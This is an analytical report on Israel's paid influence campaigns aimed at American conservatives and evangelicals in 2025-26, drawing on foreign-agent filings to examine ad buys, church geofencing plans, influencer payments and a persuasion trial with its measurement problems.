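The clearest example of the new approach is an email that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in May as a printout from a Convergence Media mailbox. The email went out on 22 April from a sender called "The Truth about Iran", with the subject line "This is how we keep America safe". It praised leaders who stand firm against the country's enemies and concluded: "That is the essence of Peace through Strength. That is America First." Republicans have used "Peace through Strength" since Ronald Reagan, and "America First" is Trump's slogan.

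The email also accused Iran of killing American troops and of building up its weapons with help from China and Russia. It asked recipients to watch a new advertisement and send the link to their friends.

In the text, "we" means Americans and "our military" means the American armed forces. The text mentions Israel only in the disclosure line. The campaign's official purpose is to combat antisemitism, but the text does not mention it. Vice President JD Vance has accused Israel of trying to undermine peace talks with Iran. Parscale rejected that charge in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*.

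The firm can send emails like this without buying space from an outlet. In another email, sent in June under the name "Allies for Peace," Clock Tower X (2026) asked supporters to share its message with their community in person. A recommendation from a friend or fellow churchgoer costs Israel nothing and carries no disclosure line.

On 3 August Clock Tower X (2026) filed three versions of an advertisement that reads "Strong allies. Safer America." The slogan presents American safety as the benefit, as the Iran email did, without naming an ally. The timing suggests that the June order paid for these advertisements.

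Some articles on the firm's websites went further into American politics. One, which Clock Tower X filed in May, was about opposition to AI data centres in the United States. Drawing on a Fox News report, it argued that anti-Israel activists, climate protesters and far-left groups were joining forces against the centres, in some cases with money from networks tied to pro-China interests. The article had little to do with Israel, except that it portrayed the country's critics as enemies of American industry.

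The "America First" language appeared in an email meant for human readers, while articles in the same batch of filings continued the older message. They disputed reports of famine in Gaza and defended Israel over the killing of journalists there. The articles were on websites that, according to the Quincy Institute, mostly get a few hundred visitors a month and exist mainly to influence chatbots.

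That language is also the best available evidence of whom the firm wanted to reach. "America First" and "Peace through Strength" are natural phrases to use in an email to Republicans but would be odd choices for the young TikTok and Instagram users whom the 2025 contract put first. However, the filed email does not include its recipient list, and the copies of the "Strong allies" advertisements do not include their targeting instructions.

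## Advertisements in The Daily Caller and Breitbart

Like Parscale's firm, Targeted Communications Global, another of Israel's contractors, paid conservative outlets. Responsible Statecraft found in the company's Justice Department filings that it had bought advertising from The Daily Caller, Breitbart and X. There is no sign that the Wall Street Journal reported these purchases. Ynetnews's account of the Journal's investigation mentions Salem but not The Daily Caller, Breitbart or Targeted Communications Global.

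Targeted Communications Global is based in Arlington, Virginia, and is registered as foreign agent number 7553. It dates from March 2019, according to a certificate it filed (Targeted Communications Global, 2025). Most of the people on its Israeli account work for an affiliate, Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose past and present clients include Senator Ted Cruz and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

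Both companies belong to the Stagwell Group, which also owns SKDK, another former contractor for Israel. Stagwell had polled Americans for Israel's Foreign Ministry that July. According to the Quincy Institute, the poll found that 66% believed Israel had killed mostly civilians in Gaza.

### What the firm bought

The firm's main product was a video campaign called "Freedom Not Terror", which posted on YouTube, X, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook from October to December 2025. The table lists the payments to outlets and platforms that the firm reported in its statement for the six months to March 2026.

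| Outlet | Amount | Date of payment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Caller | $7,500 | 13 October 2025 | not stated, probably war and policy |
| Breitbart | $40,000 | 12 November 2025 | not stated, probably war and policy |
| X | $1,976,014 | 9 January, 28 January and 11 March 2026 | almost certainly war and policy |
| YouTube | none listed | | war and policy |

These are the dates the firm paid, so the advertisements may have run earlier. The payments to X all came after the campaign's accounts had stopped posting, so the firm was probably paying bills for the autumn.

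The two news sites received about 2% of what the firm spent on advertising. The firm spent about $618,000 on production, thirteen times what it paid the two sites. Neither site's rates are public, but at an illustrative price of $10 per thousand impressions, $40,000 would buy four million impressions on Breitbart and $7,500 would buy 750,000 on The Daily Caller. A regular reader who opens several pages a day could account for dozens of those impressions.

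In July 2026 Targeted Communications Global (2026) filed a one-page breakdown from Havas, dated 27 April. The largest item was the firm's own fee for "US Strategic and Creative Consulting". Havas paid $1,545,000 a month from September to December 2025, or $6.18 million in all. It paid another $3.71 million for advertising.

By the end of March the firm had listed only about $2 million of advertising, about $1.7 million less than its advertising allowance. Its payments to outsiders for all purposes, including production and the unnamed consulting firm, came to $3.58 million, close to the whole allowance. Most likely, the firm kept the consulting money and paid every outside cost from the part that Havas called advertising. If so, "advertising" also covered casting, filming and consultants. The same could be true of the $31.5 million described as "Digital Advertising" in Clock Tower X's June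 order.

Responsible Statecraft counted more than 224 million views across the campaign's YouTube videos, while the campaign's most popular post on X had 1.7 million. A new channel rarely gets that many views without paying for them, but the firm's statement lists no payment to YouTube or its owner, Google.

LAPAM may have paid Google directly. The Quincy Institute describes an Israeli government campaign on Google, Meta and X that cost around $45 million and ran from June to December 2025. The Freedom Not Terror accounts stopped posting in the same month the campaign ended, which is consistent with direct payment but doesn't prove it.

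### Tourism or policy

Israel also advertises to American tourists, and holiday advertisements on a conservative site would not be unusual. Its tourism contractors are usually easy to recognise. MMGY Global (2024), a travel marketing firm, registered for the Ministry of Tourism and listed the ministry's commissioner for North America as its contact. Targeted Communications Global also named the ministry as its client, so a reader of its filings could reasonably have taken the Breitbart and Daily Caller purchases for travel advertising.

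On 30 June 2026, the Justice Department received an amendment in which Targeted Communications Global (2026) removed the Ministry of Tourism from the client's name and called its inclusion an "inadvertent error". The amendment arrived 37 minutes after the statement listing the payments. The old name was very close to the one Havas Media Group USA (2018) had used when it registered for its tourism work, so someone may have copied it.

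The corrected entry names LAPAM and Havas but no ministry, though the Foreign Ministry is the most likely customer. In its statement for the six months to September 2025, Targeted Communications Global reported that its registration for the Foreign Ministry had ended on 29 August, the day its registration for LAPAM began. It had done no work for the ministry under that earlier arrangement during those six months.

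The videos leave little doubt that the campaign on X and YouTube was meant to make a political case, not to promote tourism. One video, "Religious Freedom", has over 23 million views on YouTube and claims that Iran "built sleeper cells in the U.S." In it, Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, speaks of young people taught that stabbing a Christian is a sacred act. The most-viewed post on X contrasts Hamas, which it accuses of wanting to continue a "reign of terror", with the countries that had agreed to a Middle East peace plan.

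For The Daily Caller and Breitbart, the statement lists the purpose only as "Advertising", and the firm filed no copies. These advertisements were probably about policy too, because the firm paid for them while Freedom Not Terror was running, it described its work as media relations and communications, and Havas's breakdown has no line for tourism. But Sniper Advertising Services (2026) registered for the Tourism and Foreign ministries on a single form, so one contractor can do both tourism and policy work. A screenshot of either advertisement would show which kind they were.

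### Two political readerships

Breitbart and The Daily Caller are political news sites and, unlike Salem, have no sermons, Bible teaching or chain of radio stations. Most people who open Breitbart are looking for political news, while an advertisement at Salem can reach someone who avoids politics and came for a daily devotional.

Breitbart's readers are closely associated with Trump's movement. Steve Bannon, who later objected to Parscale's position at Salem, was Breitbart's executive chairman until 2018. The site has supported Israel from the start. Its co-founder Larry Solov has written that he and Andrew Breitbart planned it during a trip to Israel in 2007 and wanted it to be openly pro-Israel.

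Tucker Carlson, now one of the best-known conservative critics of Israel, co-founded The Daily Caller in 2010 and sold his stake in 2020. Its current readers may not share his views, but they belong to a part of the right that has become openly divided over American support for Israel.

The three audiences overlap. Breitbart's editor-in-chief is also a Salem host, and someone who reads Salem's Townhall may well read The Daily Caller. It is unclear whether readers of The Daily Caller and Breitbart are younger than Salem's digital audience. Nothing in the firm's filings indicates that it chose these sites for their readers' age, though Israel had good reason to want to reach younger conservatives.

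### Pitching to newsrooms

Most of the firm's recorded contact with the media involved no payment to an outlet. Its staff pitched guests and stories to journalists, logging nearly 180 contacts between 2 September 2025 and 8 January 2026. Responsible Statecraft counted 48 with Fox News, 22 with CNN, 13 with the cable news channel NewsNation, and 10 with Newsmax, a conservative rival to Fox.

Several entries can concern a single booking. On 6 October, for instance, the firm logged four emails to CNN. But the log shows when the firm was busiest. More than half of the Fox contacts date from September. The Quincy Institute notes that Israel was then facing criticism over its strike on Hamas leaders in Doha and its ground offensive in Gaza City, and that several countries were recognising a Palestinian state. The log has 14 entries for 29 September, the day Trump presented his peace plan for Gaza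 with Netanyahu beside him.

The firm also pitched outlets outside conservative media, including the BBC, NBC and Bloomberg. In mid-October, it approached five Los Angeles television stations and the Los Angeles Times within two days. Its known payments to news outlets, however, all went to conservative sites.

A sponsor that buys an advertisement decides the wording and can be fairly sure that it will appear, but readers usually recognise it as an advertisement and discount it. A guest whom the sponsor successfully pitches appears in the news itself, where viewers are more likely to trust what they hear. But the sponsor gives up control, because a producer can refuse the guest, and a presenter can ask hostile questions or invite an opponent.

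A sponsor pays the outlet for an advertisement, while a pitch costs it only the time of the people making it. Havas's breakdown does not separate pitching from the firm's other consulting, but the total consulting fee was 130 times what the two news sites received. Pitching may therefore have cost more than the advertisements, and a search limited to payments to outlets would miss it.

Matthew Gorman, the chief communications officer of Targeted Victory, is an NBC contributor and a registered agent for Israel. Responsible Statecraft reported that NBC's *Meet the Press* does not disclose his work for Israel. The report gave no example of Gorman promoting Israel on the programme, so the case shows a conflict of interest but not a paid placement.

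### Whether advertising bought favourable coverage

The firm mostly did not pay the outlets it was pitching to, as it might have if it had used advertising to win over editors. Its statement lists no payments to Fox News, CNN, NewsNation or Newsmax. Its log has no contacts with The Daily Caller and only one with Breitbart, a phone call on 16 September marked "PR Management", eight weeks before the firm paid the site $40,000. The call could have concerned coverage, but one call is weak evidence that the firm bought advertising in exchange for coverage.

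However, the log does not include any conversation with The Daily Caller about buying the space, though someone acting for the firm must have had one. Presumably the firm left out its dealings with sales departments. If so, a conversation in which a buyer hinted at what it expected in return might also be missing.

The Daily Caller's own articles are better evidence. In the weeks before Responsible Statecraft reported the $7,500 purchase, the site published several pieces critical of Israel's influence campaigns. An outlet that had agreed to favor Israel in exchange for money would be unlikely to draw attention to the effort that had paid it. The payment at least did not stop the site from criticizing those campaigns.

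The Daily Caller's critical articles are a poor test of whether money can influence the site. The payment was tiny, and the articles appeared more than seven months after it, when the site had no known Israeli business to lose. A large advertiser with a contract up for renewal would have far more leverage. The articles were also about Israel's publicity methods, which a site can criticize while still covering the war in Gaza or the conflict with Iran favorably to Israel. No one has compared The Daily Caller's war reporting before and after October 2025.

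Conor Coutts, the site's communications manager, told Responsible Statecraft that the site had "no direct transaction" with the Israeli government or Havas. This is consistent with the filing, in which Targeted Communications Global makes the payment. If no one at the site recognised LAPAM's name or knew that Israel was the customer, no one could have softened an article to please Israel.

But Coutts was speaking about the sale. Editors who saw the advertisements on the page may have guessed who was behind them, depending on the content. The site could also have looked up the buyer's name, since LAPAM is the ordinary Hebrew acronym for a government agency. The site's ignorance makes a deal over coverage less likely, but it suggests that a foreign government could buy political advertising there without anyone checking the buyer's identity.

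Breitbart received more than five times as much as The Daily Caller, but there is less evidence about whether the money affected its coverage. Favorable articles about Israel would prove little, because the site's founders set out to support the country. Its coverage of the influence campaign would be more revealing, because a pro-Israel editor could still criticize the campaign. If Breitbart ignored a story that The Daily Caller pursued, the advertising could be the reason, but so could the site's long-standing support for Israel.

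## Advertising to evangelical Christians

Israel has also hired contractors to reach conservative Christians without going through a media outlet. Show Faith by Works planned to send advertisements to the phones of people who had been to church, and Bridges Partners planned to pay social media influencers. Both worked for the Foreign Ministry and were paid through Havas.

### The church campaign as planned

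Chad Schnitger, a political consultant in Riverside, California, set up Show Faith by Works in the summer of 2025. He also leads the California chapter of the Faith & Freedom Coalition, a conservative Christian group. According to The Dallas Express, a spokesperson for Ralph Reed, the coalition's founder, said the national organisation had no role in or knowledge of the project.

Unlike most of Israel's contractors, Show Faith by Works (2025) disclosed its whole 86-page proposal, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians*. It requested $3,258,961 for a campaign in California, Arizona, Nevada and Colorado.

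| Item | Requested |
|---|---|
| Staff, office and legal costs | $1,549,000 |
| Digital advertising and website | $685,000 |
| Trailer, celebrity endorsements and merchandise | $550,000 |
| Equipment, travel and printing | $424,961 |
| Payroll administration | $50,000 |

A wish list of extras, including a second trailer and an expansion into Texas, came to another $835,000. The Forward's *Israel to spend up to $4.1 million on Christian PR campaign* included these extras in its total, but there is no sign that Israel approved them.

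The digital budget included $450,000 for what the firm called the "largest Christian Church Geofencing Campaign in US History". News coverage concentrated on this campaign, although it made up about 14% of the total request.

### How geofenced advertising works

An advertiser draws a boundary on a digital map, for example around a church and its car park. Many people let phone apps share their location, and advertising companies can access that data. When a phone appears inside the boundary at the chosen time, the company records a code that identifies the device, and often its internet address.

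The company adds the phone to a list and can buy advertising space on its screen after the service, such as when its owner opens a game or a weather app at home two days later. It can often match the phone to a television or laptop on the same home internet connection. Show Faith by Works planned to use streaming television and audio as well as display advertisements. It would monitor churches on Sundays and Christian colleges on weekdays, then "continue to target with ads" the people it had found.

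The method misses anyone who leaves their phone at home or refuses to share their location, and it can pick up a neighbour or a delivery driver by mistake. It does not need names, but advertisers can combine the data with other records. Nelson (2026), in *Israel Mounts Lavish Campaign to Win Back Evangelicals*, quoted the Catholic journalist Heidi Schlumpf, who said the conservative group CatholicVote had probably matched such data with voter rolls. CatholicVote had targeted people attending Mass in Wisconsin during the 2020 election campaign.

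### The claim of 4 million people

Ynetnews reported that Show Faith by Works claimed it could reach about 4 million people by geofencing. The firm's actual figure was 3,899,925, and it was an estimate of the "targeted Christian population" in the four states. It added together 1,279,000 people at 303 megachurches, 75 people at each of 33,299 smaller evangelical churches, and 123,500 students at Christian colleges:

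1,279,000 + (33,299 × 75) + 123,500 = 3,899,925

The firm's budget describes geofences around "every Major church" and the colleges. The megachurches and colleges account for only about 1.4 million people, but Nelson attributes all 3.9 million to the 303 megachurches, which would average nearly 13,000 people each.

The firm expected far fewer people to respond. It estimated that 117,000 to 234,000 would attend an event, sign a pledge card or agree to take part in some other way, at a cost of roughly $14 to $28 each.

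The plan allowed for about 47 million impressions over a year at an average of $8.40 per thousand, or around $396,000. That rate is more than four times the $2 limit in Clock Tower X's first contract. Television and audio advertisements raised the average, but even the display advertisements were priced at $6 to $8 per thousand. Clock Tower X had promised more impressions each month than this plan allowed for in a year, though to a much less specific audience.

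### What the firm wanted Christians to hear

The proposal has one list of messages about Israel and another about Palestinians. The first covers Israel's importance in the Bible, the long Jewish presence in the region, the country's protection of Christians and its partnership with the United States. It also includes the aim to "question the longstanding policy of a 2-state solution". For December, the firm suggested telling Christians that Israel was the birthplace of Jesus and inviting them to see Bethlehem, which is in the West Bank and under Palestinian administration.

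Most of the messages in the second list, headed "Anti-Palestinian State", are about Palestinians as a people rather than about statehood. In them, the firm accuses Palestinians of sheltering terrorists, celebrating the attack of 7 October 2023 and giving Hamas the support it needs to exist. One of the campaign's goals was "linking the Palestinian population with extremist factions", and elsewhere the firm calls its own advertisements "anti-Palestinian".

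Some of the messages were misleading. One stated that Palestinians elect Hamas's leadership, but Hamas chooses its leaders internally. Hamas won the Palestinian parliamentary election of 2006, and none has been held since.

The firm planned different versions for different congregations, including Black churches, Hispanic Catholics, and Vietnamese and Russian speakers. Pastors, some of them paid a stipend, would record many of the messages, and the firm would mail packages of maps, videos and other materials to more than 5,000 churches. A worshipper might therefore have heard Israel's arguments from a pastor and seen them in an advertisement on the same day.

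### What the firm actually did

In November 2025 Schnitger told Christianity Today that he regretted the wording of the filing, and he later told Nelson that the geofencing "was scrapped". In July 2026 Ynetnews, citing the Journal, quoted him as saying that the budget had gone mainly "to building a mobile museum with custom video displays".

Show Faith by Works' accounts for the six months to 31 March 2026 support him on geofencing and partly on the museum. The firm reported receiving $2.31 million and spending $3.33 million, but it entered every payment twice, so it actually spent $1,666,596.

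Griggs Home Service, which built the trailer for the museum, received about $351,000. That was twice the $175,000 originally budgeted, which fits Schnitger's account that he moved money to the museum, but only about a fifth of the firm's total spending. Roughly half of the spending went to staff and contractors, much of it through Graystone Public Affairs, the consultancy where Schnitger is a managing partner. Some of those people presumably worked on the museum, so "mainly" could still be fair, but the accounts do not break down their time. The firm also spent about $51,000 on a tour of Israel and nearly $20,000 on custom coins.

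The accounts list no payment for geofencing, and the firm did not tick the box for "advertising campaigns". A $10,000 payment to a contractor called National Media Agency has no useful description, and about $50,000 in credit card payments could include some small advertising purchases. Together, these payments would still fall far short of the $450,000 planned. The firm had about $647,000 left at the end of March, so only later accounts can rule out a geofencing campaign after that date.

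The celebrity endorsements do not seem to have happened either. The firm had budgeted $350,000 for them and named the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Stephen Curry among its possible spokespeople. Neither appears in the accounts, and Pratt's representative told the Journal that nobody had contacted him.

Some of the material the firm distributed was much milder than the proposal. In June 2026 Show Faith by Works (2026) filed postcards of the Judean Desert and the Sea of Galilee with Bible verses, along with a label naming the Israeli Foreign Ministry. The postcards are not evidence of what the museum shows visitors on its screens.

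The firm's original description of its work includes a geofencing campaign that Schnitger says he abandoned. The U.S. Department of Justice index, which runs to August 2026, shows no amendment to that description.

### How the churches responded

The firm's list contains about 510 churches, although The Dallas Express counted roughly 600 and Nelson more than 900. It consists of the 303 megachurches in the four target states, just over 200 churches in Texas, and three in Utah and Wyoming. Texas, Utah and Wyoming were part of the optional expansion, so the Texas churches were not in the main plan, even though they received much of the attention.

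Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to pay US pastors a stipend to spread the word* reported that pastors and congregations seemed unaware of the campaign, and that some had concerns about Israel's methods. The Dallas Express asked 20 of the Texas churches whether they were involved, and none replied. In California, Shasta Scout's *Registered Israeli foreign agent has its eye on three churches in Redding* covered the plan as local news. The largest Redding church listed is Bethel, where the firm put attendance at 11,000.

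The clearest objections came from denominations. Colleen Moore, who works on peace and justice issues for the United Methodist Church, called the project "a dangerous campaign" and said anti-Palestinian advertising went against the church's principles. A commission of the Baptist General Convention of Texas asked church leaders to sign a letter to the Justice Department calling for a ban on foreign governments using tracking technology to send messages to worshippers without their consent.

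Nelson, who reported both objections, wrote that all the Methodist churches on the list were in Texas, but the list also includes Glide Memorial in San Francisco. Some of the other churches would probably have been more receptive. Jack Graham, the pastor of Prestonwood Baptist Church near Dallas, was among the evangelical leaders who met Netanyahu in Washington in July 2024.

Schnitger told Nelson that he had a fairly long list of churches willing to host the project and that none of them were in the original filing, but he did not name them.

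### The Esther Project

Bridges Partners called its influencer campaign the Esther Project. It is easily confused with Project Esther, a plan that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, launched in 2024 against pro-Palestinian groups in the United States.

Two Israeli consultants, Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi, formed Bridges Partners in June 2025. Steinberg had worked with evangelical groups as Israel's tourism commissioner for North America from 2014 to 2018. According to The Forward, the firm planned to recruit five or six influencers at a time, each of whom would post dozens of items a month on Instagram and TikTok.

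The pay of about $7,000 a post that news reports often cite is an estimate by Responsible Statecraft, not a rate in the contract. The magazine subtracted other costs from the firm's invoices and concluded that about $553,000 was available for influencers. It divided that sum by the 75 to 90 posts the firm expected over the same period and got about $6,100 to $7,400 a post.

The average depends heavily on the number of posts. Five influencers who each posted 24 items a month would produce 120 in the first month alone, and three months at that rate would lower the average to about $1,500. The firm may have counted posts differently in different documents, for instance by counting one video on two platforms as two items. The $7,000 figure is an average calculated from a plan, so it does not show that anyone received that amount for a post.

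The known payments to individuals are for other kinds of work. On 2 September 2025 Bridges Partners paid $7,880 to the company of Matt Brown, an evangelist with a million Facebook followers, and $2,000 to Mark Forrester. Both payments were for consulting, according to an excerpt from The American Conservative's reporting in the Ron Paul Institute's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content* (2025). The American Conservative could not establish what Brown's fee was for. Brown had publicly supported Israel for years. The American Conservative also reported that Forrester was apparently the communications chief of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

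Stefanie and Caleb Rouse, evangelical influencers who post about marriage and prayer, own a company that received $4,500 from an Israeli contractor in 2025. The stated purpose was "strategic marketing promotion". The documents do not connect the money to any post, and it could have been for a post, advice or introductions to other influencers. Ynetnews, which relayed the Journal's finding, did not name the contractor. The Rouses did not respond to the Journal.

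### Compared with buying space in an outlet

The advertiser writes the message in both geofencing and a Breitbart advertisement. Breitbart can refuse to run an advertisement, but a church cannot refuse geofencing because it is not selling the advertising space. Its pastor might never learn that the congregation was a target. Churches could refuse the mobile museum, because a trailer needs a church's permission to park outside.

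Influencers usually put a sponsor's message in their own words. The sponsor has less control than it would over an advertisement, but followers may find the message more convincing because they trust the influencer. The Daily Caller received $7,500 for advertising, about as much as the highest estimate of the payment for a single Esther Project post.

The law requires a label on material distributed for Israel in all these cases. A proper label on a geofenced advertisement would identify the sponsor but would not show that people were seeing it because they had gone to church. Without a label, an influencer's post can look like a personal opinion. A complaint to the Justice Department concerns influencers who did not register as foreign agents.

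Unlike a direct payment to an outlet, geofencing would normally appear in the contractor's accounts only as a payment to an advertising company, with no mention of any church. The churches' names are public here because Schnitger's firm filed its planning documents in full. Influencers' posts are public, and the accounts may show a payment to a company, as they do for the Rouses, but an outsider cannot connect the two without the contract or a label on the post.

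## Starboard's persuasion trial and the evidence of effect

Israel's American contractors have mostly promised quantities, such as 50 million impressions a month or a set number of influencer posts. In October 2026 Israel ordered a trial with a harder goal, to find out what it costs to change an American conservative's mind.

Shaw found the terms in a Justice Department filing of 28 October. Starboard, legally Olympic Media LLC, is a digital marketing firm in Arlington, Virginia. It signed the $500,000 agreement, which describes a 120-day "multichannel persuasion pilot", on 13 October. Starboard first assembles an audience and measures its baseline opinions. It then distributes content continuously, runs polls and does "sentiment analysis", which usually means using software to sort posts and comments into favourable and unfavourable.

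If the 120 days began at signing, the trial will end on 10 February 2027, so there are no results yet. Everything-PR's *Israel's FARA Firms* (2026) ranks Starboard's as the largest Israeli contract on the register for October, but it is worth about 1% of Clock Tower X's.

Starboard's client is LDRS Group, a Tel Aviv influencer marketing firm acting for the State of Israel. Kurunç (2026), in *Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows*, identified LDRS as an Israeli unit of Stagwell, the parent company of Targeted Communications Global. LDRS is therefore Starboard's go-between with Israel, as Havas is for most of the other contractors. It had filled this role at least once before, in October 2025, when Davis Media (2025), which named Havas as its go-between on another form, registered for the Foreign Ministry "through L.D.R.S Group LTD".

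LDRS is also paying for a $250,000 trial by Bimot Digital, a Tel Aviv company that registered on 20 November. Bimot will train four to six English-speaking Israeli debaters and send them to American campuses and public places for ten days. They will film unscripted arguments with people who consent, and Bimot will pay to promote the clips for up to 12 weeks. According to Kurunç, the agreement names LDRS as the paying party and "not the Ministry", and the filings do not identify the Israeli body providing the money.

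Bimot's targets are at least 80 short videos and 10 million impressions. The budget works out at $25 per thousand impressions, although it also has to cover training, travel and filming. Bimot could meet both targets without changing anyone's opinion.

### What Starboard sells

Starboard has received thousands of dollars from Trump's joint fundraising committee. It runs several political websites and social media channels, including PolitiBrawl on Substack and YouTube. It also markets access to a database that it says contains more than 25 million verified conservatives, equal to about a third of Trump's 2024 vote total.

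The 25 million figure is Starboard's own. "Verified" could mean that an email address works, that the person has given money to a Republican, or that the name matches a voter file, and these definitions would produce very different lists.

Starboard also says on its website that it acquired Parler's user base in 2023. Apple, Google and Amazon had cut off Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Starboard sold the platform in December 2024. It is unclear how many former Parler users are on the list of 25 million, or how many still read messages sent to the addresses they gave.

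Spread over the whole database, $500,000 would come to two cents a person, so the trial can regularly reach only a fraction of the list. "Audience construction" presumably means choosing that fraction. Starboard might choose conservatives who have begun to doubt Israel, or people who tend to open its emails. A good result among eager readers would be weak evidence of how the rest of the list would respond.

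Starboard's ownership of websites and channels could also make its placements for Israel harder to trace. Clock Tower X had to buy space from Salem, and Targeted Communications Global had to buy it from Breitbart, so both purchases left a record. If Starboard runs Israel's content on its own channels, its supplemental statement will show no payment to an outlet. Only the copies of its materials, if it files them, would point to those placements.

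### Cost-Per-Converted-Voice

Starboard has to give its client a figure called "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice". Shaw took this to be the cost of changing one person's views on Israel. That is the most likely reading, because online shops use the similar term "cost per conversion" for the advertising cost of one sale. But LDRS specialises in influencers, so a "converted voice" could also be someone who starts speaking up for Israel.

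A shop can count its sales, but Starboard cannot observe a change of mind directly and has to estimate it from polls. Take an invented example. Starboard sends content to one million conservatives, and the share with a favourable view of Israel rises from 50% before the trial to 52% after it. Two percent of a million is 20,000 people, so the cost is:

$500,000 ÷ 20,000 = $25 per converted voice

The numbers in the table are invented, and this calculation attributes the entire rise to Starboard. A ceasefire or a speech by Trump during the same four months could have caused some or all of it. The usual solution is to randomly pick some people from the same list, send them nothing, and poll them at the same times as the others. Both groups live through the same news, so any difference between them beyond chance should come from the content.

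| Background trend | Received the content | Comparison group | Effect of the content | Cost per converted voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion stable | 50% to 52% | 50% to 50% | 2 points | $25 |
| Opinion improving a little | 50% to 52% | 50% to 51% | 1 point | $50 |
| Opinion improving more | 50% to 52% | 50% to 52% | none | no figure possible |
| Opinion worsening | 50% to 47% | 50% to 45% | 2 points | $25 |

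A poll of only the people who received the content would give the same result in each of the first three rows. In the last row, it would suggest that the campaign had backfired, even though 20,000 more people were favourable than would have been without it. Most of those 20,000 would have kept a favourable opinion they would otherwise have lost, so "converted" would be an odd word for them.

Two political events have already fallen within the trial period. The American midterm elections took place three weeks after the contract was signed, and on 5 December Kurunç's outlet, Clash Report, reported that the Israeli politician Gadi Eisenkot said he had formed a government. A change in Israel's leadership could well change American conservatives' view of the country, regardless of what Starboard sends them.

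Starboard is unusually well placed to test whether the content persuades people, because it has a list of individuals and can withhold the content from some of them at random. A company buying banners on Breitbart could not easily do this. It is unclear whether the contract requires a comparison group.

Even with one, the polls could mislead. People who dislike the content may unsubscribe or ignore the second survey, leaving a friendlier group to answer it. Sentiment analysis covers only people who post or comment, and most readers do neither. Starboard also has a commercial interest in the results it is measuring, since a low cost per converted voice would help it argue for a larger contract.

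### Complaints from Jerusalem

There is no published measure of persuasion for the rest of the campaign. Americans' views of Israel continued to worsen while the public diplomacy budget grew to more than four times its 2025 level. The Quincy Institute notes that by 2026 more Americans told Gallup they sympathised with the Palestinians than with the Israelis.

Some in the Israeli government think Parscale's work has not helped. Time magazine published an investigation of that work in July 2026, and Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reported the frustration in Jerusalem: "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse." Three days later, *Inside Israel’s costly US influence operation* (Eichner, 2026) quoted a senior official as saying, "We paid a lot of money, but the situation only kept getting ..." Eichner's article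 also covered the Time investigation, so the two quotations may well be versions of one remark. The official is anonymous and offered no data beyond the general trend.

Officials inside the Foreign Ministry also dispute who controls the money. Senior officials told Eichner that much of it had bypassed the ministry's professional staff. The minister, Gideon Sa'ar, had given the main responsibility to the director general, Eden Bar Tal, and to Eran Shayovich, whom Eichner describes as an outside adviser. Officials who lost control of a budget have a motive to call the results poor, though they could still be right.

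Shayovich defended the programme in a December 2025 post, quoted by the Quincy Institute, that listed "quite a few successful pilots" and a 30% budget increase among its achievements. He added that nine months was too short to change public opinion fundamentally. That is reasonable, but the budget increase is not evidence that the programme persuaded Americans.

Avi Cohen-Scali, the director general of Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry, said he was unsure how to measure the success of influence work and relied instead on figures such as impressions. In 2024 he had declared an earlier campaign, Voices of Israel, a failure "by every conceivable parameter". His ministry does not run the Parscale contract, but counting reach is common to the whole effort. After a trip to Israel for 1,000 American pastors in December 2025, its organiser, Mike Evans, cited 30,000 social media posts and more than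 20 million viewers. Three people told Time that Parscale's campaign paid influencers according to the reach and engagement of their posts.

Israel may have better information in private. Ynetnews reported that Parscale regularly returned to Israel to brief officials, and that he told the Journal one of his aims was to learn people's biggest concerns about Israel while "reporting the responses to the Israeli government". Replies to his firm's text messages could show which arguments start conversations, but they would be a poor guide to opinion because people who answer a stranger's text about Iran are not typical.

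These reports did not stop the spending. LDRS hired Starboard three months after the complaints appeared. No source links the trial to the complaints, though an official who had paid for impressions and seen the polls fall might well ask for a cost per converted voice.

### Signs of success and backlash

The Quincy Institute concludes that Israel's new tactics have "so far proved insufficient" to counter the loss of support, which it attributes to Israeli policy. It also warns against underestimating the infrastructure Israel is building. These positions are compatible, since a campaign can win some people over while overall support still falls. The paper's polls, documents and interviews make a good case that the campaign has not reversed the trend, but the paper does not estimate what would have happened without it.

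Israel's Foreign Ministry paid an advocacy group $93,000 to bring 16 young conservative influencers to the country. One of them, Lance Johnston, told Jewish Insider that he had been "pretty anti-Israel before the trip" and was now fine with sending Israel weapons. His is the closest case on record to a conversion. If he were the only one, converting him would have cost the full $93,000, but he can repeat Israel's case to his followers, whereas an ordinary reader of an advertisement usually has no following.

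However, an influencer who went on a similar trip lost 15,000 Instagram followers after posting about it. Anastasia, a Christian in Florida who had turned against Israel over the war in Gaza, remained critical after receiving Clock Tower X's text messages. "Just because actions can be justified doesn't mean they can be excused," she said.

Israel has had more visible results when it asked people to do something. In 2024 it spent more than $800,000 advertising its entry in the Eurovision Song Contest, and the singer, Eden Golan, came second in the popular vote. It used similar tactics in 2025 and came second overall. Eurovision lets each viewer vote many times, so a committed minority can have a large effect. Advertising can get existing supporters to act without creating new ones, and a public opinion poll counts keen and lukewarm supporters equally.

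The campaign also seems to have damaged Israel's relations with parts of the Trump administration. After the United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal on 17 June 2026, a senior American official noticed several pro-Trump influencers posting nearly identical criticisms of it, according to Ynet's report on the Time investigation. Vance then told the podcaster Joe Rogan that figures linked to Israel were running a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" against the administration's diplomacy, and he told the influencers he believed were involved to "go to hell."

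Parscale denied any part in an effort to undermine Trump, and the similarity of the posts does not show who arranged them. But the payments harmed Israel either way, because officials who knew that an Israeli contractor was paying conservative influencers had reason to suspect others who took Israel's side. Eichner went further and wrote that the campaign had backfired. Vance's anger supports that claim about the administration, but it does not show that advertisements turned ordinary conservatives against Israel.

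### What falling polls can show

The decline in Israel's popularity rules out the most ambitious claim for the campaign, that it could win back American opinion within a year or so. It does not show that the campaign had no effect, because opinion might have fallen further without it.

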